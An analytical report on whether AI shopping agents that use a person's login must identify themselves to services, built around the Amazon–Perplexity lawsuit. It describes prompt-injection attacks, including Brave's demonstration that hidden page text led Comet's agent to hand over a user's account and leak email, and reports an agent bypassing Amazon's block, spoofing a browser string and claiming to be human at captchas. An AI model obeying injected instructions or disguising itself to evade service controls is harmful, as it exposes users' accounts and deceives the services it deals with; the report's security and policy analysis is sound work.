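# Should AI agents that use a person's login identify themselves to the services they use?

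## What a service sees when an agent uses a person's login

AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that take actions on a person's instruction, such as buying goods, posting messages, writing code and changing account settings. An agent often uses the person's own login on a website, so its requests look to the company behind the website like the person's own. Online shops, browser makers, courts and standards bodies disagree about whether the agent should have to identify itself. Some hold that it need not, since it is only the person's tool. Others hold that it must, and that the website may then turn it away. A third view is that the agent should have to identify itself, but the website should be able to refuse it only for good cause.

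In this report, the *user* is the person whose login the agent uses and for whom it acts. The *operator* is the company or person that runs the agent software, and the *service* is the website, app or internal system that the agent uses. *Credentials* are whatever proves to the service that a request comes from a given user, such as a password or a key.

### Amazon and Perplexity, 2024 to 2025

The question became public through a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed Amazon orders for paying subscribers through a small number of accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba (2025), writing on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, objected that this broke Amazon's Prime membership terms and made returns hard for customers. By Amazon's account, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store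 until the two companies had settled on terms.

In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant, at first only to subscribers paying $200 a month. The Assistant could also shop on Amazon, but it used the customer's own account, whereas "Buy with Pro" had used an account belonging to Perplexity. Amazon could now see who the customer was, but could no longer see that Perplexity was involved.

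PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the following dates from Amazon's complaint. On 4 August 2025 Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents in its store must act openly. Amazon says he replied that Comet was not "agentic". On 19 August Amazon added a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customer accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that bypassed it. Amazon complained to the chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September. On 2 October Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. Kaba's letter of 31 October set a deadline of the following Monday, and on 4 November Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco.

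Nearly all of this account comes from one party. Perplexity's public reply on the day of the lawsuit dealt mostly with other points. It called the suit a "threat to user choice", as Retail Dive reported, and stressed that Comet keeps customers' login details on their own devices. A district judge barred the agent from Amazon accounts in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban in August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court let that decision stand in September.

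Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself in the *User-Agent string*, a line that a browser or other web program sends with each request to state what software it is. Amazon's terms for agents, which ConductAtlas reproduces, require every request from an agent to include "Agent/" followed by the agent's name in this string. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the same string as Google's Chrome browser.

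### How an agent works inside a browser

Suppose Ana has an account with an online office supply shop and asks the assistant in her browser to reorder the printer cartridge she bought last time.

When Ana last logged in, the shop's server checked her password and sent her browser a *cookie*, a string of characters unique to her. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back with every later request to that shop, so the shop can recognise her without asking for the password again. The cookie stays valid for a period called her *session*, and anything that can make her browser send a request during the session can act in her name.

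The best public description of what happens next is in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), a court brief supporting Perplexity, written for a digital-rights group and four other organisations. It divides Comet into three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, the Assistant that runs inside that browser, and the AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser exchanges data with the shop. The brief is partisan, but the appeals judges found this description consistent with how both companies characterised the system, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). For Ana's cartridge, the sequence is as follows.

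1. Ana types her request into the assistant's panel, next to the shop's page.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it, with her request, to the operator's servers, where the AI model runs.
3. The model works out the next move, for example a click on "Your orders", and the servers send that instruction back to Ana's computer.
4. The assistant carries out the click in her browser. The browser then sends the shop a request for the order page, with Ana's cookie attached, exactly as it would after a click of her own.
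5. The shop returns the new page, the assistant takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the order has gone through.

The model never needs the cookie or the password for any of this. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on a technology blog, compares it to a person at the keyboard, who does not look at cookies either. The agent only needs to share the browser's stored data when it opens a page. Without that data, it could look at the shop's public pages but could not buy anything as Ana. McSherry and colleagues add that Comet keeps the password on the user's device and never sends it to Perplexity. Kaba, for Amazon, pointed instead to Perplexity's terms of use, which he reads as granting the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Both can be true, because one claim is about how the software works and the other is about what the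 company has reserved the right to do.

The operator does receive a good deal, though. Every screenshot of Ana's account page goes to its servers, with whatever is on that page.

The shop receives the same requests wherever the model runs. Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity could ship a smaller model inside the browser and run everything on the user's machine without changing those requests. The browser's location does matter, because some agents use a browser on the operator's own computers, and their requests come from the operator's network address. That gives the shop at least one clue, which it doesn't get with Comet's design.

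### The line in the shop's log

A web server normally writes one line in a log for each request it receives. When the assistant confirms Ana's order, the shop's line might look like this:

```
203.0.113.24  ana_m  [12/Jun/2026:18:42:07]  "POST /checkout/confirm"  200
"Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36
 ..."
```

The first item is the network address of Ana's home connection. The next items are her account name (which the shop looked up from the cookie), the time, the action (confirming an order) and a code meaning that the action succeeded. The rest is the User-Agent string. If Ana had pressed the button herself, only the time would be different.

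From this line the shop cannot tell:

- whether Ana or a program confirmed the order;
- which company runs the program, if there was one;
- whether Ana asked for the order at all. Text hidden in a web page can hijack an agent, an attack called *prompt injection*, and an order that came about in this way would leave the same line;
- what limits she set, say one cartridge for no more than €40, or an instruction to check with her before paying;
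- that a picture of her order history has just gone to a third company.

Some of these gaps are older than AI agents. The log line has only ever shown that someone or something was using Ana's browser, not that Ana herself was at the keyboard. Her son or a thief with her laptop would have left the same record. Shops have long assumed that whoever has the cookie is the customer, because that was nearly always a safe assumption.

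The User-Agent string does little to identify what sent it, because anyone can write anything in it. The string above names several browsers or their components because for years websites searched the string for a familiar name and served worse pages to browsers they did not recognise. Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and Brave also send Chrome's string much of the time for the same reason. So if Amazon is right that Comet sent Chrome's string, that was not unusual for a small browser.

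In its complaint, Amazon objects both that the string misnamed the browser and that nothing in the request marked the agent's clicks as the agent's. Putting the word "Comet" in the string would have fixed only the first problem, because people also browse by hand in Comet, and Amazon still would not have known which clicks were the agent's. According to the complaint, other browsers with agents do send a different string when the agent is acting. This is not technically hard. Amazon's own program for fetching web pages when a customer asks a question puts its name, Amzn-User, in the string beside the usual browser names.

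But a service has more evidence than its log. Browsers differ in many small technical traits, which together form a *fingerprint*. PPC Land quotes the complaint as saying that Amazon's engineers "spent significant time" on forensic analysis to separate Comet's fingerprint from ordinary customer traffic. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises an allegation that Amazon could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human customer's, which seems slightly at odds with the quoted passage. Most likely, the ordinary record did not separate the two, but the forensic analysis did for a while. The barrier of 19 August shows that Amazon could identify the agent. If Amazon's account of the next day is right, an operator can quickly undo that work.

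### Four things an agent could disclose

People do not always mean the same thing when they say an agent should "identify itself." Ana's assistant could convey at least four separate facts to the shop.

The most basic disclosure is that a program, not a person, is placing the order. It need not include anyone's name.

If the agent identifies its operator, the shop knows which company or person to contact or block when something goes wrong. A product name is less precise than the name of a legally responsible company, and both are less precise than an identifier for the particular copy of the agent that was working for Ana that evening.

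**Who authorised it.** The shop already has Ana's account name, but a valid session cookie shows only that she logged in at some point. Disclosing authorisation means telling the shop that Ana gave this agent the task.

**What it may do.** This covers the limits of the task: one cartridge, €40, no changes to her address or saved cards.

An agent can disclose any one of these without the others. Amazon's rule about "Agent/" and a name covers the first and part of the second, but not the third or fourth. Amazon could in principle have traced the accounts behind "Buy with Pro" to the operator, but the accounts did not identify which customer had asked for the goods. The shop's ability to check any of these statements depends on signatures and special credentials that an ordinary browser session does not include.

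The timing of the notice also matters, because Ana and her assistant share one session. She may log in by hand, let the assistant find the cartridge, and then press the last button herself. A single notice at the start of the session would label some of her own clicks as the agent's. Amazon's terms avoid this by requiring the label on each request the agent makes, so the operator's software must track which requests are the agent's.

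A requirement to tell a service's servers about an agent won't inform its staff, or vice versa, unless someone has built a link between the two. The shop's server can log a label in the User-Agent string, apply a rule to it or ignore it, but normally no person reads it. If the wrong cartridge arrives and the assistant writes to customer service from Ana's account, the employee who opens the message sees Ana's name, while the label is only in a server log. Telling the employee would take words in the message itself or a mark beside the name. A closing line such as "sent by Ana's assistant" would inform the employee but be of little use to a server deciding whether to allow a purchase.

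### Impersonation and delegation

Identity engineers, who design login systems, distinguish *impersonation*, in which the service sees only the user, from *delegation*, in which it sees both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. Impersonation in this sense implies no bad intent. Ana may have asked for it, but her consent does not make it delegation, because the difference lies only in what the shop can see. Falsely presenting the name of another person, company or agent is *spoofing*, which is closer to what Amazon alleged about the Chrome string. Under "Buy with Pro" the service saw an account belonging to the operator and no user, which is neither impersonation nor delegation.

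*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online logins, makes the fullest argument for moving from impersonation to delegation. South finds that impersonation is also common outside shopping, when programs exchange data directly, without web pages. Services often record an agent's call exactly as they would record the user's own, so nobody can reconstruct afterwards who did what. Under delegation, the agent would present a credential naming both Ana and itself, and the shop could log the order as placed by this assistant for Ana. The shop could also give the assistant fewer rights than she has, and cut it off without locking her out.

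South considers agents that work through a browser the hardest case because they operate the pages made for people and so bypass the controls that services have built for programs. He calls it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. Amazon's engineers managed to do so, but only for a day.

Delegation also works only if the shop can accept a second name and knows what to do with it. Most shops offer a login form made for one person, which Ana's assistant can use today without the shop's help or permission. Educated Guesswork observes that proposals to give agents their own identity are poorly suited to sites that don't cooperate.

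## The case for an agent that looks like its user

In a blog post published the day Amazon sued it, and quoted by Digital Commerce 360, Perplexity wrote that publishers and corporations have "no right to discriminate against users based on which AI ...". It added that a person's user agent works for that person, "not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon". The first remark appeared under the heading "Private". Perplexity regards a user's choice of assistant as the user's own affair, and thinks the user's privacy depends on being free to make that choice.

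On this view, the shop selling the printer cartridge should simply see an order from Ana. The main objection is to telling the shop that a program is acting and which company runs it. The shop already knows from her login whose authority is behind the order, and the limits she set for her software are not the shop's concern.

As a series of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Ana may look at the shop's pages, see her past orders and buy things with her account.
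2. The assistant does only these things, with her login and on her instruction, so it needs no permission beyond hers.
3. A shop has no right to know what software its customers use to reach it.
4. So the assistant does not have to tell the shop that it is there.

Hardly anyone disputes that Ana may use her own account, but in the case between Amazon and Perplexity, lawyers fought over whether an assistant needs permission of its own. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argue in their joint *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that a tool acting at the user's request and with her consent "stands in the user's shoes". News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group that supported Amazon, replies that users cannot "pass along" their access to password-protected pages once the site's owner has told the third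 party to stay out. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon compared Perplexity to an arsonist who blames the postman for a mail bomb, and Perplexity objected that this treats its users as mere deliverymen. The Knight First Amendment Institute reported that in August 2026 the appeals court took the user to be the one who accesses Amazon.

But an assistant with permission to act may still have to identify itself. A neighbour with Ana's collection slip may pick up her parcel, and the clerk may still ask who he is. So the argument depends on the claim that a shop has no right to know what software its customers use. Defenders of the argument support this claim with the history of the web browser, a comparison to other tools, and the needs of people who investigate powerful companies.

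### The browser as the user's agent

Web standards engineers have long called the browser a "user agent", and holders of this view take the term literally. Nottingham (2020) explains the idea in *The Internet is for End Users*, written on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the engineers who write internet standards. The browser stands between the service and the person. It runs the service's code only in a closed-off area, so people don't have to trust a website with everything on their computer. People who dislike one browser can switch to another, which gives browser makers a reason to look after them. Nottingham asks standards writers to favour users when their interests conflict with other people's. He counts both people at a keyboard and people represented by software as users.

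The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, gives similar advice in *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026). It ranks the needs of users first, then those of people who write web pages, then those of browser makers.

Both documents advise people who design standards, and neither gives anyone a legal right. The W3C adds that its ranking "isn't absolute". The ranking also places companies that make browsers, as Perplexity does, below companies that write web pages, so Perplexity can rely on it only where its interests are the same as its users'.

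Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork and used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, applies this tradition to AI agents and is "squarely on team 'user agent'". He argues that customers who use Comet on Amazon do so deliberately, because they prefer its way of shopping. Amazon places some products high in its search results because sellers paid for it. An agent can skip those products and sort by what the customer asked for, so Amazon has a commercial reason to oppose agents, and a label would make it easier for Amazon to act against them.

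The suspicion that services would misuse a label has some history behind it. Rescorla recalls that Amazon warned its customers that Honey, a browser extension that finds coupons, was a "security risk". McSherry and colleagues, in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief, note that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which does not compare prices across shops. They also cite an estimate that airlines cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year by undermining fare-comparison services. These examples show how a service might misuse a label, but they are a weaker reason for having no label, since a rule against unfair refusals would address the same worry.

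Rescorla mainly objects to websites controlling which software their visitors use. He doesn't think a website's terms should dictate this, or that the software's maker should be held responsible when a visitor ignores those terms. He also opposes *attestation*, in which a browser proves to a website what software is running, because websites could use it to shut out software they dislike. He doesn't claim that agents should hide what they are.

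Rescorla also describes a case that weakens the premise about permission. The technology lets an operator send the browser on Ana's computer commands unrelated to her request, and the shop would still see her browser and her cookie. He does not accuse Perplexity of doing this. But the assistant "stands in her shoes" only as long as it follows her instructions, and the shop can't check whether it does.

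### Why browsers borrow each other's names

The User-Agent string offers the best historical support for this view, because browsers that identified themselves accurately in it were at a disadvantage. Nottingham (2010), the engineer who later wrote the advice about end users, proposed adding a sentence to the web's main technical standard that discouraged browser makers from putting other products' names in the string to show compatibility. Adam Barth replied that many would ignore this. He wrote that several people working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, badly wanted to clean up the string, but the word "Safari" in it was "massively important" to making Chrome work on real websites.

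Vivaldi, a small browser that uses Chromium's code, tried a compromise by adding its own name after the usual borrowed ones in its user agent string. In *User Agent Changes*, the company complains that websites often blocked it, served it the wrong pages or showed needless warnings, "based solely on the User Agent". The same sites worked perfectly when Vivaldi's name was hidden. Vivaldi says the blocking often came from competitors and from powerful technology companies. Because of these problems, it now mostly sends Chrome's string.

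Browser engineers at Google write in *User-Agent Client Hints*, a WICG draft for replacing the user-agent string, that existing strings contain "a fair number of lies". They call it "outright wrong" for a website to block the users of a particular browser. They see some truth in the objection that bots could hide more easily if ordinary browsers revealed less, but not enough to justify making everyone else easier to identify.

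This is good evidence that honest labels can lead to bad refusals, but weaker evidence that an agent should have no label. The draft still has browsers send their brand name and main version number with every request by default, and holds back only finer details such as the device model. Vivaldi hid its identity, but pages behaved in it as they would in Chrome, so websites had no technical reason to turn it away. An agent that chooses and buys things, by contrast, behaves differently from a browser that waits for clicks.

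Automated programs also have their own naming tradition. McSherry and colleagues praise the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of old web pages, as an example of valuable automation, and the program that collects those pages has a published name, archive.org_bot. Ana's assistant has something in common with both a browser and archive.org_bot, so the history of browser names isn't enough to decide which custom it should follow.

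### Screen readers, password managers and ad blockers

Defenders of the view point out that services do not normally learn what other software their customers use. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, a post on the lawsuit, lists tools that also gather information from a page or change it after a user has logged in: ad blockers, price trackers, translation tools, screen readers for people with low vision, and pop-up blockers that protect people with photosensitive epilepsy. McSherry and colleagues warn that a website with the power to forbid Comet could forbid password managers and screen readers too. They cite a similar threat from 2020, when Facebook sent a legal demand to the makers of the Friendly Social Browser, which changed how Facebook looked to its users.

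The strongest support for the comparison comes from the W3C, which tells designers never to let websites detect assistive technology (tools that people with disabilities use, such as screen readers). The W3C's reasons are that a website could refuse or restrict the people who rely on these tools, and that it would learn sensitive information about people who may be vulnerable. The W3C has a similar rule for private browsing mode, which some people use for their own safety, because an employer, a parent or a partner might control the website.

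Suppose Ana is blind and uses the assistant because the shop's pages work badly with her screen reader. Then the assistant is assistive technology, and a shop that refuses all agents shuts her out. I think this is the hardest case for anyone who wants agents to identify themselves and services to be free to refuse them.

 The W3C's second reason matters less here. So many people without disabilities use agents that a label would reveal little about her.

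The tools on these lists also differ from an agent because they can't choose the wrong product and buy it. A screen reader reads the page aloud, and Ana picks the cartridge. A password manager fills in a box, and an ad blocker hides parts of the page.

### Journalists, researchers and testers

People who investigate a service sometimes need software that the service cannot recognise. ProPublica's journalists wrote a program that behaved like an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. In a study of Airbnb that both civil-liberties briefs cite, researchers used browser automation to send hosts inquiries that differed only in the guest's name. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. If these programs had identified themselves, Amazon and the hosts could have treated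 them differently from ordinary customers, and the results would have meant little.

The ACLU's lawyers add evidence that legal threats alone stop such work. Meta threatened New York University's Ad Observatory, which gave Facebook users a browser extension for sharing the political ads they saw. In a survey of 167 academics and researchers about work on the social network X, respondents reported diverting, delaying or cancelling more than 100 studies. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X.

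Both briefs, however, are about whether American anti-hacking law should punish the makers of automated tools. A court could accept all their arguments and still leave open whether a shopping agent should identify itself. Mozilla's *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet* explains why the company joined McSherry and colleagues' brief. It acknowledges that agents raise many difficult legal and policy questions, but objects to using that law to settle them.

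Fewer users also need secrecy than the general argument covers. An investigator has to look like an ordinary customer, but Ana does not have to when she orders a cartridge. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress protect public-interest research that respects people's privacy, and a disclosure rule could exempt the same researchers. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a researcher, and a service under investigation would be a poor judge.

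### Mistakes, speed and scale

An agent can go wrong in ways that a browser cannot. Rescorla, who defends agents, writes that AI models invent facts and misread instructions, and that nobody yet has a complete defence against prompt injection. The browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet. When the user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, instructions hidden on the page led the agent to give an attacker control of the user's Perplexity account and to leak email from their Gmail. Instructions hidden in an Amazon product photo might similarly lead an agent to buy goods for the attacker or write fake reviews.

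Rescorla answers that a serious flaw in an ordinary browser could do the same damage, and that such flaws appear in almost every browser release. He doubts that Amazon worries about browser makers who are slow to fix them. The comparison is fair for the worst case but less useful for judging how often attacks will happen, because a working browser exploit is valuable and criminals have better uses for it than stealing an iPad. Rescorla accepts that if prompt injection became easy and cheap, attackers might well use it against Amazon's customers.

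Perplexity's lawyers argued that the harm had not appeared. After the agent had operated for eight months, Amazon had produced no dissatisfied customer, no survey and no figures for lost sales, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*. This is some evidence in Perplexity's favor, but Amazon could not easily tell the agent's orders from everyone else's, so it would have had trouble counting the agent's mistakes even if there were many.

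The ACLU's lawyers address speed by quoting a federal court that compared automated data collection to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. The comparison works well enough for a single customer. The shop can limit the number of orders per hour on Ana's account without knowing who or what places them, and an order for one cartridge doesn't burden anyone.

An agent that looks like its user causes a problem when many people use the same one. If an update makes the model misread some price labels, ten thousand customers may order the wrong thing on the same day. The shop would see only unrelated people making the same odd choice, and it could not tell which company to call. This is a reason for an agent to disclose which company runs it, even if the shop has no business knowing which software any one customer prefers.

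### After the service has asked

Most software on the web never identifies itself, and people generally don't consider that dishonest. Perplexity's position was different by the autumn of 2025 because Amazon had demanded, in Kaba's letter, that it identify its agent regardless of how a customer started it, and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store.

If a shop has no right to know whether it is dealing with an agent, Perplexity could refuse to say, but that would not justify a false answer. A customer's right to withhold her age from a shop does not give her a right to lie about it. So if Perplexity's chief business officer did tell Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", the argument for silence does not excuse him. Captchas, the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human, raise the same problem. Rescorla accepts that an agent may claim to be human when it faces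 a captcha, and thinks this is simply part of what an agentic browser does, but the agent is then making a false statement rather than staying silent.

Defenders of this view have a good reply, at least about the User-Agent string. If a service could require software to identify itself just by asking, every service would add that request to its terms. Rescorla imagines a website whose terms forbid ad blockers, which could then sue Brave, a browser with a built-in ad blocker, for failing to identify itself. When the Vivaldi browser did identify itself, websites blocked it.

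Vivaldi, though, explained on its website why it was changing its user-agent string. Using another browser's name got it past automatic filters, and anyone who wanted to could still find out which browser it was. Perplexity could similarly have told Amazon that Comet's assistant works inside customers' sessions, and that Perplexity would not label the assistant's requests because it expected Amazon to block them.

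## The case that services are entitled to know

In a public statement about its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon wrote that apps which buy things for customers "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". On this view, Ana's assistant has to identify itself to the office supply shop, and the shop may then turn it away.

A shop could have a good reason to know about the assistant without having a good reason to refuse it, so the demand for disclosure and the demand for a right to refuse need separate support. Amazon tends to make them together. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, interprets Kaba's letter as allowing Comet to stay if it identified itself. But Amazon also said in its public statement that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove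 Amazon from Comet. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) reserve the company's right to limit any agent at its "sole discretion".

The law professor Eric Goldman is torn about such a power. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a guest post on his blog, he writes that server owners need it to fend off attacks but will also claim more of it than they need.

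### Amazon's reasons

Kaba gives most of Amazon's reasons in his letter. The comparison with other trades comes from the public statement.

| Reason | What the shop would need to know |
|---|---|
| Monitoring agents and restricting harmful conduct | That software is acting, for rules that cover all agents; the agent's name, to restrict only one |
| Protecting customers' data | The agent's name, because flaws differ from product to product |
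| Quality of the shopping experience | That software is acting, to adapt the shop's pages; the agent's name, to report a fault |
| Cost of tracing undeclared activity | That software is acting |
| Practice of delivery apps and travel agencies | The operator's name |

If a shop knows only that a program is acting, it can allow agents fewer orders per hour or make them confirm the total before paying. But if it doesn't know which company runs each agent, it would have to restrict every agent because of one company's mistakes. Kaba adds that openness lets services and operators discuss problems, which also requires the service to know who the operator is.

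Amazon's terms require the label, which gives both facts. They also forbid agents from imitating human typing speed or solving captchas, and require them to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human.

The cost of tracing agents can't by itself justify requiring them to identify themselves. Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000, according to PPC Land, and much of the work went into telling Comet's agent apart from ordinary customers. These losses count against Perplexity only if Amazon had a right to know which visitors were agents. Similarly, a shop that hired detectives to find out which customers use coupon apps could not charge those customers for the investigation.

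The comparison with delivery apps is also weaker than it looks. A delivery app usually deals with the restaurant under its own name, so the restaurant knows about it, whereas Ana's assistant orders in her name and pays with her card. Some intermediaries have also operated without a business's permission. Ryanair spent years in court against Booking.com over tickets sold without the airline's permission, and delivery apps used to list restaurants that had never agreed to it, until states began to legislate. California's Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020 requires an app to have an agreement with a restaurant before it delivers the restaurant's food. That law helps Amazon's case because it is a precedent for giving businesses a say over which companies take orders for them.

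### Prompt injection

In the security argument, Kaba cites reports of attacks on Comet, including prompt injection, in which text on a page hijacks an agent. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the page as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Educated Guesswork gives the example of an employer who asks a model to rate a job candidate and attaches the résumé. If the résumé begins with "very highly, like 10/10", the model reads those words as part of the request and may rate the candidate very highly. An attacker can also hide the words in a picture, where no human reader would notice them.

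In a large online marketplace, the most likely attacker is an outside seller, who might put instructions in a product photo telling Ana's assistant to choose his cartridge, or to buy ten.

Rescorla replies that a serious browser flaw could do the same damage. That is a good answer for a single attack, but browser makers can usually fix a flaw with an update once they know about it, and no such fix exists for prompt injection. Rescorla mentions CaMeL, a Google project, as interesting work that still falls short.

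The comparison with browsers also gives services a reason to ask agents to identify themselves. Most browsers send their name and version with each request, so a bank can block a version with a known flaw. If Comet's agent is just another piece of browser software with flaws, a shop could reasonably ask for its name and version too.

With a label, the shop could ask Ana to confirm an unusual order, or suspend one company's agent after researchers published a flaw in it. The label would not show which orders came from a hijacked agent, because the agent would send the same label whether or not it was hijacked. To catch a bad order, the shop would need to know the limits Ana set. If it knew that the assistant could buy one cartridge for no more than €40, it could reject an order for an iPad. Amazon's rule on agents does not require them to share these limits, though doing so would improve security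 the most.

Writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) called Amazon's security argument "weak". Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Perplexity argued that it had dealt with the risks and that the expert could not fully reproduce the attacks. The judges were deciding whether Amazon needed protection before a trial, so their finding covers only the evidence Amazon had presented by then. Researchers had shown that attacks on Comet were possible, but Amazon had not shown that they were harming its customers.

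### The shopping experience and advertising

Kaba writes that Amazon has spent billions of dollars on a store that helps customers find products by price, reviews, delivery speed and their own shopping history. He argues that Comet's agent may miss the best price or delivery method. For example, he says, it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery the customer already has on order.

But Ana chose her assistant, and she can stop using it if it shops badly. Smith found the harm to Amazon "more abstract" than in an earlier case, where customs officers had held up goods that a company had already promised to new customers. It was also unclear how much shoppers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

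Kaba's letter leaves out another of Amazon's interests, its advertising revenue. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* puts that revenue at $19.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts $83.34 billion for the year. Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026) reports that Perplexity's lawyers argued this revenue was Amazon's central concern. An agent can skip sponsored products, so Amazon would have a motive to keep out even one that shopped perfectly. That makes it hard to take the argument about quality at face value.

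Advertising gives Amazon a better argument for disclosure than quality does. Its advertisers pay for people to see their ads. According to Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land quotes, the company has to detect and remove ad views by agents before billing advertisers. If it misses some, advertisers pay for ads that nobody saw.

Publishers have the same problem. PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026) describes a court brief in which Digital Content Next, a publishers' association, reports that the online magazine Salon lost an advertiser worried about non-human traffic. The brief also cites an estimate that invalid traffic costs advertisers $63 billion a year, but that figure covers bots and fraud of every kind, so it is weak evidence about assistants like Ana's.

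For honest billing, a service needs to know only that software is using the account. It doesn't need to know the agent's name or refuse the agent.

### Prices, fraud and liability

Many sellers assume their customers are people when they set their terms. A shop may offer free returns because few customers will return a cartridge and buy it again when the price falls by one euro, but an assistant could do so every time. The shop has an interest in knowing about the assistant, but it is doubtful that Ana owes the shop protection from customers who accept its offer. The shop could charge for returns instead.

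Fraud checks give services a stronger reason to know when an agent is acting. Shoppers pause, scroll and mistype, and a program testing stolen card numbers usually does not, so shops look for the difference. An honest assistant that works at machine speed may look like a thief, and the shop may cancel Ana's order. If the assistant imitates a person's pace, her order goes through, but as more agents do the same, the check becomes less useful and other customers lose some of their protection against thieves. Amazon's ban on imitating human typing makes sense for this reason, whatever the company's other motives. A label would help only if thieves could not easily copy it.

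Liability is less clearly a reason for disclosure. Amazon's terms make account holders responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. If a shop with similar terms receives an order for 100 cartridges from Ana's assistant, it can try to hold her to the order even if it didn't know about the assistant.

A shop needs the operator's name to make a claim against the company whose software made the mistake, although courts have not settled when such a company has to pay. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of cases. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, which supported Amazon, objected that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent.

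### Services for people only

Some services exist so that people can deal with other people. Suppose Ana belongs to an online support group for people with her illness, and she tells her assistant to keep up with the conversation while she is away. The other members confide in the assistant, thinking it is Ana. They did not choose to confide in software, and they would probably write differently if they knew. Dating sites, opinion surveys and online chess raise the same problem.

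This is the strongest reason to disclose that software is acting, because it doesn't depend on the service's commercial motives. The members need to see a notice beside the message, but they don't need to know who operates the assistant.

People already write with help from spelling checkers and translation programs, and few readers expect to be told. An assistant's help is different when Ana hasn't decided what to say. A message she writes is still hers if her assistant corrects the grammar, but if it replies while she sleeps, the other members are talking to a program. A group would have to set its own rule for cases in between, such as a reply that Ana approves without reading closely.

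Product reviews are a milder case. Amazon's terms forbid reviewers from misleading others about where content came from. Readers assume the reviewer has used the product, but Ana's assistant never has.

### When one person acts for another

The law already has rules about whom people must name when they act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, allows a representative to make a contract without revealing that she is acting for someone else. The person she represents can usually enforce the contract, and the other side can enforce it against them.

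The other side may cancel, however, if the representative falsely denied acting for anyone and either she or the person she represented had notice that the other side would have refused to deal with that person. The English case *Said v Butt* (1920) went further. A theatre had refused to sell a first-night ticket to a man who had quarrelled with its management, so he had a friend buy one without saying whom it was for. The theatre turned him away at the door, and the judge held that he had no contract with it.

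Ana's situation is the reverse, because the shop knows her name but doesn't know about her assistant. The rules on hidden parties protect people from discovering that they have contracted with a stranger, and the shop contracted with the person it expected. Amazon objected to Perplexity's software, not to the customers who used it. A court would have to stretch the exception to cover an objection to how a customer places an order. Even then, the remedy would be to cancel Ana's order, which is of little use to a shop that was happy to sell her a cartridge.

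The rules on signatures come closer, because they cover cases where the reader sees the name of the person who gave the authority. By custom, a secretary who signs a letter for her employer adds her own name and "p.p.", short for a Latin phrase meaning "through the agency of". Under Britain's Bills of Exchange Act 1882, this mark on a cheque or similar document gives notice that the signer has limited authority, and the signature binds the employer only within those limits. But under the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted, a representative with authority to sign a cheque can bind her employer by signing only the employer's name, without mentioning herself.

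These rules therefore give the shop little right to know about an honest assistant that stays silent. Amazon has a stronger case under them if an operator gives a false answer to a direct question, knowing that the service would refuse the agent. The rules also suggest that disclosure would have a disadvantage for shops. If Ana's assistant signed "p.p." and stated its limit of one cartridge, the shop would find it harder to charge her for 100.

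All of these arguments are analogies, because a program can't be a representative in law. The *Restatement* treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and Smith called Comet's Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

### Amazon's own buying agent

Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent shops on other companies' websites. A customer picks a product in Amazon's app, and the agent orders it from the retailer's site with the customer's contact, payment and shipping details, according to 9to5Mac. Digital Content Next told the court that this agent clearly identifies itself and does not use customers' logins, so it is not a perfect parallel to Comet.

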